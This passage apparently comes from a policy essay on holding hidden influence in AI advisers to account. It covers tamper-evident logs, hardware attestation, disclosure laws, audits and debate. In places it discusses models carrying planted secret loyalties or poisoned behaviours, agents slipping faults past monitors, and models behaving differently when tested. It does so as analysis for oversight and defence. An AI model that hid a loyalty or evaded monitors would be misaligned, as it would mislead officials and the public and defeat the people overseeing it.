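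| Changes to the model | Auditors and regulators | Decide whether an earlier audit still applies |
| Which model gave an answer | Users and auditors | Test the right model |
| The model's part in a consequential decision | People affected and the public | Ask for the evidence and challenge the decision |
| The developer's use of AI in its own work | Regulators | Judge whether people could have caught a fault in training or testing |

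Recording every use of a model would be pointless. According to *AI Integrity*, 64 per cent of American federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, so a note on each document would soon mean very little. A ministry could keep detailed records only for decisions that exceed a certain cost or affect someone's rights. The record should state what the model did, since correcting a briefing's grammar is very different from choosing the studies it cites.

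### Records that reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to change a record unnoticed. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

Suppose the contractor who runs the ministry's model logs every change to the system prompt. If rₙ is record number n and H is the hash function, the fingerprint of that record is:

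hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on its own record and the previous fingerprint. On 3 March the contractor tells the model to be constructive about government programmes, and the new prompt becomes record 41. Record 42, added in April, includes the fingerprint of record 41. If the contractor later removes that instruction from record 41, the record's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one in record 42.

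The contractor could get around this by recalculating record 42 and everything after it. It therefore has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to somebody it doesn't control, such as the audit office. When the auditors recalculate the chain, a rewritten version won't produce the fingerprint they already hold.

A long log is quicker to check if its fingerprints are combined in pairs, then the results are combined in pairs, and so on until only one remains. An auditor can then use about 20 fingerprints to confirm that a record belongs to a log of a million entries, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to help expose fraudulent website certificates.

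The contractor can deposit fingerprints without revealing its prompts. If a record is short enough to guess, the contractor should add a random number to it before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider could try likely texts until one matched the fingerprint.

A valid chain shows that nobody altered the records after the deposit, but the contractor could still have logged one prompt and used another, or left a change out.

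### Checking which model is running

Hardware attestation can connect such records to the machine that gives the answers. It works roughly like this:

1. The chip manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each processor and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. When a server starts, the processor calculates fingerprints of the software it loads. That software then calculates fingerprints of the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and its system prompt.
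3. The ministry sends the server a new random number, so that the server can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs the fingerprints together with the random number.
5. The ministry checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the model that the auditors tested.

The ministry also needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested server. Otherwise, the operator could present one machine for inspection and send answers from another. Apple combined these methods in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024. An iPhone sends its request only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log.

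Attestation requires trust in the chip manufacturer and in the security of the key. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted such keys from some processors, and a company that runs its own data centre has the same access.

Even a perfect log and a valid attestation can't show that a model has no hidden leaning. If the owner of the training colleges had already arranged for the model to be trained to help him, the attestation would only prove to the ministry that it was using that model. A complete record of the training data might not expose him either. *AI Integrity* cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. It recommends monitoring models in use as well, because certainty about their integrity may never be possible.

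Attestation is useful because it can show whether the model that produced a particular briefing is the one auditors tested. If the ministry is using a different version, the audit results may not apply.

### What developers publish now

Some developers publish a model specification. Anthropic released a constitution for Claude in May 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, and the February 2025 version forbids the model from pursuing its own agenda by steering users. That gives auditors a definite claim to test, but such a general promise doesn't specify how the model should weigh six evaluations of retraining that disagree.

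Anthropic has published the main system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025. Outsiders can use a record of old prompts to test how each one changes the answers. But the prompt doesn't determine everything a model does. Grok 4, for example, searched for Musk's opinions without any instruction to do so. Published prompts also cover only the developers' own products. A contractor that builds the ministry's tool on one of these models writes its own prompt, which the ministry will probably see only if the contract requires it.

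*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several others, according to Stanford CRFM's own summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The share of companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent, but the researchers had approached a different set of companies. Of the nine companies in both editions, all submitted reports in 2024 and seven did so in 2025. Individual cases provide clearer evidence of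 a retreat. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, then withheld all three in 2025.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing resources, how people use their models and what effects those models have. Secrecy about use and effects matters most for hidden influence, because without that information outsiders can't tell how many public bodies rely on the same model. Companies tended to publish safety and capability tests, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. A company that lets people download its models isn't necessarily open about the rest. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all offer downloads, and all three scored in the bottom half for transparency.

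The index measures how much companies disclose, so a high score is not evidence that a model gives neutral advice. The score also partly reflects effort, since companies that prepared their own reports did considerably better.

### Reporting the use of AI inside the developer

Reports on new models seldom describe how much of the development work the company left to AI. Apollo Research's Pistillo and colleagues warn that companies are handing their research over to AI agents, and they propose a set of figures that would show how much. They want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to turn the proposal into a standard. Companies would report the figures to the government in confidence, publish them in their safety reports, or do both, and independent assessors would check them.

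One figure to disclose is a miss rate. Testers would plant faults in the agents' work, such as a code change that secretly lets an intruder in, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose they plant 200 faults. The monitors flag 180, but reviewers wrongly dismiss 30 of those, and staff happen to notice 5 of the 20 that the monitors missed. The company has missed 45 faults, or 22.5 per cent. If it counted only the faults its monitors missed, the figure would be 10 per cent.

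Other industries already do this. American airport security inserts images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to test samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate performance, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. A company could also inflate its results by planting obvious faults, which is a good reason to have an outsider choose them.

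Another figure to disclose is the time between an agent's action and an effective human response. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A company that reported only how quickly it began reviewing flags would leave out most of that delay.

For decisions, the proposal asks companies to report:

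- how much AI leads each type of research task, and any line of research in which it leads every task, since a company-wide average could hide this
- how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking anyone
- which decisions only people may make, such as releasing a model or weakening its supervision
- how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals about those decisions
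- every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway

Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions, but it hasn't named them.

These figures would be more informative than the share of code that AI writes, because they show whether people can still catch a mistake. They would be less useful for detecting bias, because a slanted briefing may contain no obvious error for a reviewer to reject. A ministry could adapt the method by occasionally giving officials practice briefings that omit important studies and counting how many the officials send back.

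### What the law requires

By early December 2026, most of the main disclosure rules in Europe and California had taken effect, but New York's had not.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August 2026; older generative systems have had to mark their output since 2 December | Notices that people are dealing with AI, machine-readable marks, and labels on deepfakes and some published text | Users and the public |
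| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Technical documentation, and safety reports on the most capable models | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and notice of serious incidents within 15 days | The public and state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar publications, registration, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases | The public and state officials |

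The disclosures required by Article 50 would give the minister's officials little new information. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains that providers must design their systems so that users are informed they are dealing with AI, but the officials already know this because they chose to use an AI model. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) adds that organisations must label certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest when they publish it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

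A ministry that published the retraining briefing would normally meet both conditions for that exemption, so the briefing would carry no label. The exemption makes sense if review makes the text the ministry's own, but the analysts in the farm experiment also reviewed their agent's work and still followed its leaning on most decisions. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* stresses that the Article was never meant to require labels on everything AI produces.

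The AI Act will require organisations to tell individuals when they use certain high-risk systems to help make decisions about them. These include systems that decide who gets into vocational training, so an applicant whom the retraining programme turned down might benefit. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. They wouldn't cover the welder, because he lost his subsidy through a decision about a national budget rather than about him individually.

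The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing hidden influence. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess several serious risks from their most capable models, including harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do. It specifically mentions high-stakes decision-makers. This description would seem to cover a model with a secret loyalty to the college owner, but it might not cover a leaning nobody chose, because nobody had a strategy. The company sends its safety report to the AI Office, so the ministry's own auditors might never see it. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties for these models are binding and have applied since August 2025.

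The two American laws focus on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A slanted briefing would almost certainly not count, even if it wasted billions. New York has since revised its law to follow California's more closely (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

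The New York report on a new model must include its release date, languages, intended use and any restrictions on use, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. None of these would reveal that the model favoured retraining programmes. The rules on internal use are more promising. A large developer's safety framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its supervision. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance calls for quarterly risk summaries. Regulators could ask for Apollo's figures in those summaries, but existing law doesn't specifically require them.

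### Objections to relying on disclosure

Many people don't read labels, and users of an experimental chatbot often missed advertisements in its answers even when they were labelled. Labels can also mislead people who do read them. European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* describes experiments in which AI labels made people less willing to believe accurate claims. In other experiments, labelling some material made the rest seem more truthful. If a ministry labelled only the briefings that a model had written in full, officials might trust the others too much, including any based on studies a model had chosen.

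Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a label shows how content was made, but not whether it is true or who is responsible for it. People who intend to deceive are also the least likely to add one.

These are good arguments against relying on labels, but a disclosure can work even if most people ignore it. Few voters read a politician's register of interests, but one journalist who does can inform the rest. Software can help too. Wan and colleagues found AI agents useful for searching for companies' disclosures, although people still had to check each result. An auditor would need to be careful about using the ministry's own model for this.

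*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, makes a broader case against transparency, disputing the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. An organisation can bury the important facts in a mass of accurate documents, and a description of a system may soon be out of date. Disclosure also changes little if the people who receive it have no power to act. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines. For the ministry, that would mean examining the model itself, who chose the question, and why the auditors used the same model.

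This objection is stronger against some disclosures than others. A disclosure is informative to the extent that it would probably have been different if the facts had been different. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have a leaning or to be neutral. Its developer would publish a statement of neutrality 99 per cent of the time if the model were neutral, and perhaps 95 per cent of the time if it were not. Reading the statement should raise the auditor's confidence that the model is neutral only from 50 to 51 per cent. Suppose also that a paired test would find no leaning 95 per cent of the time if the model were neutral, and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. That result should raise her confidence from 50 to about 83 per cent. The full results of one repeatable test can therefore be more informative than a long policy document, provided that the developer couldn't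 run the test many times and publish only the best result.

Openness can also weaken security and make audits less reliable. A published system prompt may help an attacker get around its restrictions, and a developer that knows the audit questions can train its model to pass them. Auditors can reduce the second risk by depositing a digital fingerprint of their questions before the test and publishing the questions afterwards. Anyone can then confirm that the auditors didn't change the questions to suit the result.

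Other information may have to stay with a regulator. New York will let developers redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they justify the redactions and keep records. This is reasonable, but the most sensitive evidence is often the most useful. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, the company redacted much of the decisive evidence. Pistillo and colleagues also note that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. Someone independent of the company therefore needs to see the unredacted version.

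Conflicts with privacy are harder to resolve, because a useful record of the ministry's briefing would include the officials' questions. Some may contain details of individual claimants, and others may be half-formed ideas that an official would not want published. If officials expected their questions to be made public, they might use a chatbot on their own phones instead, and the auditors would have no record.

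The ministry can reduce this risk by keeping the conversations in a restricted archive, letting auditors read a sample in confidence, and publishing only a summary of what the model did. The tamper-evident log can hold fingerprints of the conversations rather than their text. If the law later requires the ministry to delete a claimant's details, the ministry can erase that conversation without breaking the log's chain, though auditors can no longer check what the conversation contained.

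## How those behind the influence could be held to account

Suppose the records are complete, and the auditors show that the ministry's model left out three studies because it favoured retraining. Accountability in Bovens's sense still requires someone to answer for this to a forum that can do something about it. Several people and companies helped produce the briefing, and they answer to different forums.

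### Where the chain breaks

| Who must answer | To whom | With what evidence | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officials who edited the briefing | The minister and the state's auditors | Drafts and working records | A reprimand or a critical report |
| The minister | Parliament | The briefing and her stated reasons | Loss of office |
| The contractor that runs the model | The ministry, under the contract | System prompts and logs | Damages or the end of the contract |
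| The developer | A regulator or court, if a particular law applies | Training records and internal tests | A fine or an order to change the model |

All four can reasonably defend their conduct. The officials checked every figure. The minister relied on advice that the state's auditors had found sound. The contractor met the terms of its contract, which covered security and reliability but not the choice of studies. The developer never saw the briefing and owes Parliament no explanation of it. Accountability is strongest for the minister, who knew little about the model, and weakest for the developer, which was best placed to find the model's leaning.

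Parliament could invite the developer to give evidence, but a foreign company may refuse. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a British parliamentary committee investigating disinformation, and the committee could not compel him while he stayed abroad.

A forum with full legal powers can also fail if its evidence comes from the system in dispute. Between 1999 and 2015, British prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 people who ran local post offices, relying on shortfalls recorded in Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. English courts presume that a computer works properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the defendants had little access to such evidence. In 2019, after the claimants had obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors and testimony from one of its former engineers, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused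 the shortfalls.

Horizon was ordinary software, and its calculations had correct answers. The ministry's auditors are in a harder position because they consulted the same model as the officials, and there is no missing money to make anyone doubt the model.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. A person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she can predict and control it well enough. But a learning machine acquires behaviour that its makers did not choose and its operators cannot foresee, so neither group meets this condition. The machine itself cannot be held responsible either.

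The argument applies best to a leaning that nobody chose. It doesn't excuse the owner of the training colleges if he had the model secretly trained to help him, because he intended the result.

The problem of many hands would remain even if everyone understood the model perfectly. The contractor's instruction, the developer's training and the officials' light editing might each have been harmless alone. When many people each contribute a little, it can be unfair to blame any one of them for the whole result.

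One way to address both problems is to assign duties in advance. Employers are already legally liable for many of their employees' mistakes, even those they could not have predicted. The ministry's contract could require the developer to run paired tests before each update, the contractor to log every prompt, and a named official to confirm how the model chose its studies. A developer that skipped the tests would then be at fault even if it had not foreseen the leaning.

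This settles who is accountable, but not who deserves moral blame. It seems fair to make the company pay compensation, because it chose to sell a system it couldn't fully predict, and it can insure itself or charge more to cover the risk. These reasons may not justify treating the company as a wrongdoer, and Matthias might object that it is unjust to punish a company for something it couldn't control.

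Duties can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. An official who has to certify 40 briefings a week could easily end up in that position.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive assigns responsibility in advance for some harms. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it doesn't require the injured person to prove fault. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help the welder whose wage subsidy the ministry ended to pay for retraining.

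### What European law prohibits

If the ministry were in the European Union, the most relevant prohibition would be Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. A breach has four elements:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
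3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

A secret loyalty to the college owner would probably satisfy the first element, because he meant the model to mislead. The word "purposefully" makes that element much harder to prove for a leaning that nobody chose. The Act doesn't require an intention to cause harm, and an unintended distortion can satisfy the second element, but a regulator would still have to show that the technique itself was manipulative or deceptive.

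The second element is easier to meet. A minister who sees three of six studies and believes they are a fair selection can't make a properly informed decision.

The third is difficult when the leaning is slight. Suppose half of all officials would choose option A without the model, and 55 per cent choose it with the model. If the model moved nobody the other way, 5 of every 55 officials who chose A would otherwise have chosen B, so the chance that the model changed a given choice of A is about 9 per cent. Even if 86 per cent chose A, the rate at which the farm analysts followed their agent, the chance would be 36 out of 86, or about 42 per cent.

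A court that asked whether the model had probably changed a particular decision would have to answer no in both cases. Yet a shift from 50 to 55 per cent would change 50,000 decisions in a million. Because the Act also protects groups, a regulator could use a randomised trial to argue that the model had distorted the behaviour of officials as a whole. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument.

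Proving significant harm would be harder still. If each of the 50,000 changed decisions cost a different person €40, the total would be €2 million, but nobody would have lost much. One of the Act's recitals, introductory passages that help courts to interpret it, mentions harm that accumulates over time. That would help a person who suffered many small losses, but it is less clear that a regulator could add up small losses suffered by different people. If both options were equally good, there might be no measurable loss. A slight leaning spread over millions of decisions would therefore probably escape the ban, unless someone had planted it and many people had suffered real losses.

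Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision has the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain what part a high-risk AI system played and the main elements of the decision. This right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but people probably won't be able to rely on it until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

An applicant rejected by the retraining programme might eventually use Article 86, though the welder could not. Even the applicant would receive an explanation of only one decision, which might be accurate without showing that the system had treated thousands of similar people the same way.

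The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may be more useful, because its account of harmful manipulation also covers large populations, with particular emphasis on influence that people can't reasonably detect. Since the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, the European Commission could penalise a developer for failing to look for manipulation, without proving that manipulation had changed anyone's decision. The weakness is that companies largely set their own thresholds for acceptable risk.

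A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to punish since August 2026, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.4 billion in the first case and €600 million in the second. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so the ministry might pay nothing.

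### Outside checks in late 2026

American states have concentrated on having outsiders examine companies' work. Illinois became the first to require this on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the main difference from the earlier laws in California and New York. Two Californian laws followed in September, and later that month six technology companies signed an accord at the White House.

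| Check | What outsiders can inspect | Who pays | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance with the law, using unredacted documents | The developer | A published summary and redacted report; possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | An AI system's risks, if its developer volunteers | The developer, at market rates | No automatic penalty, but a court may consider the audit |
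| California AB 1405 | The conduct of auditors, not of models | Auditors, through registration fees | Removal of the auditor from the state's register and referral to the Attorney General |
| White House accord | Whether the company's own controls work | Presumably the company | A board committee must see that the company fixes the problem |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to show | No law settles this | Whatever the agreement allows |

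The audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028 and cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

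But a developer whose model favoured retraining could pass the audit every year, because the audit tests whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, and both concern catastrophic risks. The Act defines these risks much as California's SB 53 does. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce the Act, yet the Act entitles the Attorney General to see the audit report only with the redactions the developer is allowed to make. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine for a repeated violation is 0.015 per cent of a year's revenue, so publicity might well worry it more.

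California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating auditors called "independent verification organisations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to use one, and an audit that met the state's standards would be relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also describes the framework as voluntary. Companies might still choose to be audited, because a favourable audit would help them in court.

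AB 1405 will ban unregistered people from carrying out AI audits for compliance with state law from January 2029. The official digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators weakened one safeguard. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version stops them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit.

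In Illinois and California, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor still hopes to win next year's contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested an alternative with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In the experiment, officials assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

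Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's leaning. Still, a state could assign AI auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, if there were enough qualified auditors.

Other governments are considering similar systems. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and that Virginia has ordered a feasibility study.

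The White House accord of 29 September is much looser. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord's full title refers to "Super Intelligence", but the administration uses this term for AI in general, including current models.

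*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord creates no common auditor or standard testing method. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* asks companies to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment", particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An auditor could stretch "alignment" to include slanted advice, but the company does not have to allow this. The last layer of oversight is also weak against a chief executive who has planted a loyalty in the company's model and controls the board.

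The accord says that its steps might later become law. Until then, a company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment, or perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers.

Some developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged to match it at OpenAI. An evaluator who sees daily work could notice things an annual report would leave out, such as a new training rule that rewards praise for government programmes.

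American regulators already place examiners in the largest banks, and those regulators can order a bank to change its behaviour. An embedded evaluator, however, has only the powers the company grants, and may come to share the staff's assumptions after years among them. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how a company can limit what even a well-placed outsider publishes. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. They note that two proposed federal laws would go much further by letting cabinet secretaries use emergency powers over AI, although those powers are meant for dangers far more obvious than a slanted briefing.

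Government examiners have conflicts of interest too. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that officials could use the access they need to check a model for hidden loyalties to shape its behaviour. It wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. It argues that developers might welcome this, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could truthfully reply that the evaluator would find it. That reply would be convincing only if the evaluator's methods were much better than today's. Congress would also need to give the evaluator an independent means of analysis, because congressional offices use the same few models as everyone else.

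### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, trustees and some financial advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty. They must avoid conflicts of interest or obtain the client's informed consent to them, and they can't secretly profit from their position. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that technology companies that hold people's data should have similar duties, and a legislature could extend the idea to AI advisers.

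The main advantage is that nobody has to prove what changed a particular decision. In English law, a trustee who makes a secret profit must usually hand it over even if the beneficiary lost nothing. If the developer took money from the training colleges, the ministry could recover it without showing that the minister would otherwise have rejected retraining.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. A statute could put users first, but a company that depends on advertising would then have difficulty both obeying the law and staying in business. It is also hard to decide who counts as the client. A model perfectly loyal to a minister might help her hide unfavourable studies from Parliament. Public bodies would need a duty owed to the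 law and the public as well as to the person using the model.

This remedy would work fairly well even if the court used the same model as the ministry, because bank records and contracts can reveal a conflict of interest without the model's help. They could also expose the developer behind a superintelligent adviser. They would not reveal a bias that nobody chose or a goal of the system's own, because no money would change hands.

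### Rival advisers and the right to object

The forum can use a rival adviser to challenge the first one. The ministry could have one model argue for retraining and another argue against it, with the minister as judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A judge who can't find the answer alone may still recognise a flaw once somebody points to it. In an idealised mathematical version with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments can reach correct answers to problems thought to be far harder than any she could solve alone.

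Khan and colleagues tested a practical version in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI models argued about a story that the human judges had not read, and could support their claims with verified quotations. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. But every question had a right answer, and the judges could trust the quotations.

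Debate works well for identifying the ministry's missing studies, because an opposing model need only name them and an official can confirm in minutes that they exist. It works less well for disputes over values, because the minister may be persuaded by the better debater. If both models share a leaning, the opposing model may never raise the most important objection, which is a particular danger when the auditors also use that model. Against a superintelligence, debate depends on breaking a long argument into steps that a person can check. Some true arguments may not break down that way, and a dishonest debater could hide an error in a very long chain of steps.

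People outside the ministry can act as rivals if they have a right to contest its decisions. EU data protection law already lets people contest some fully automated decisions about them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So a company can't always avoid the law by having an employee approve the software's recommendations. The same reasoning might cover an official who routinely follows a model's assessment of individual claimants.

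An appeal brings in local facts that the model lacked, and many appeals together may reveal a pattern. A tribunal adds little if it asks the same model whether the claimant is right, so it should hear the claimant and examine the original documents before consulting any model. If a superintelligence gave reasons that no tribunal could follow, the tribunal could still require the ministry to justify the decision in terms people understand and overturn it if the ministry couldn't, though this would also overturn some good decisions.

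### Whistleblowers and decisions reserved to people

An engineer who saw a suspicious training instruction could save auditors millions of tests by reporting it. The Illinois law protects employees who report dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law also lets protected employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees.

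These special protections are narrow. In Illinois they cover staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. An engineer on the product team who discovered that the model's advice leaned towards retraining would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators could fix this by protecting any employee or contractor who reports undisclosed influence over a model's advice.

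Whistleblowers know what they saw without consulting the forum's model, so they remain useful when everyone relies on one system. They are little help with a leaning that nobody knows about. There may also be fewer of them as developers hand more work to AI agents. A secret loyalty that once required 20 engineers might eventually require two, and both might be part of the plan.

Governments could also reserve some decisions for people, as Apollo Research proposes for AI companies, so that somebody can refuse. The rule might cover large budgets, prosecutions, changes to the law and the choice of AI supplier. But approval can easily become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a developer's admission that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

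The person making a decision needs some independent basis for it. A minister could have a small group of economists write their own assessment before anyone consults the system, then publicly explain any large difference between that assessment and the system's advice. If auditors also had their own assessment written first, they could question the ministry without first asking the system whose advice they were examining.

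With a superintelligent adviser, the economists might understand too little to judge the recommendation, leaving the minister to either trust it or ignore it. Parliament could still limit what she committed to. It might fund retraining for two years in randomly chosen regions, end the money automatically unless members voted to renew it, and have officials who don't use the model collect the employment figures. That would show whether the programme worked, but not whether the model had favoured it over another that would have worked just as well.
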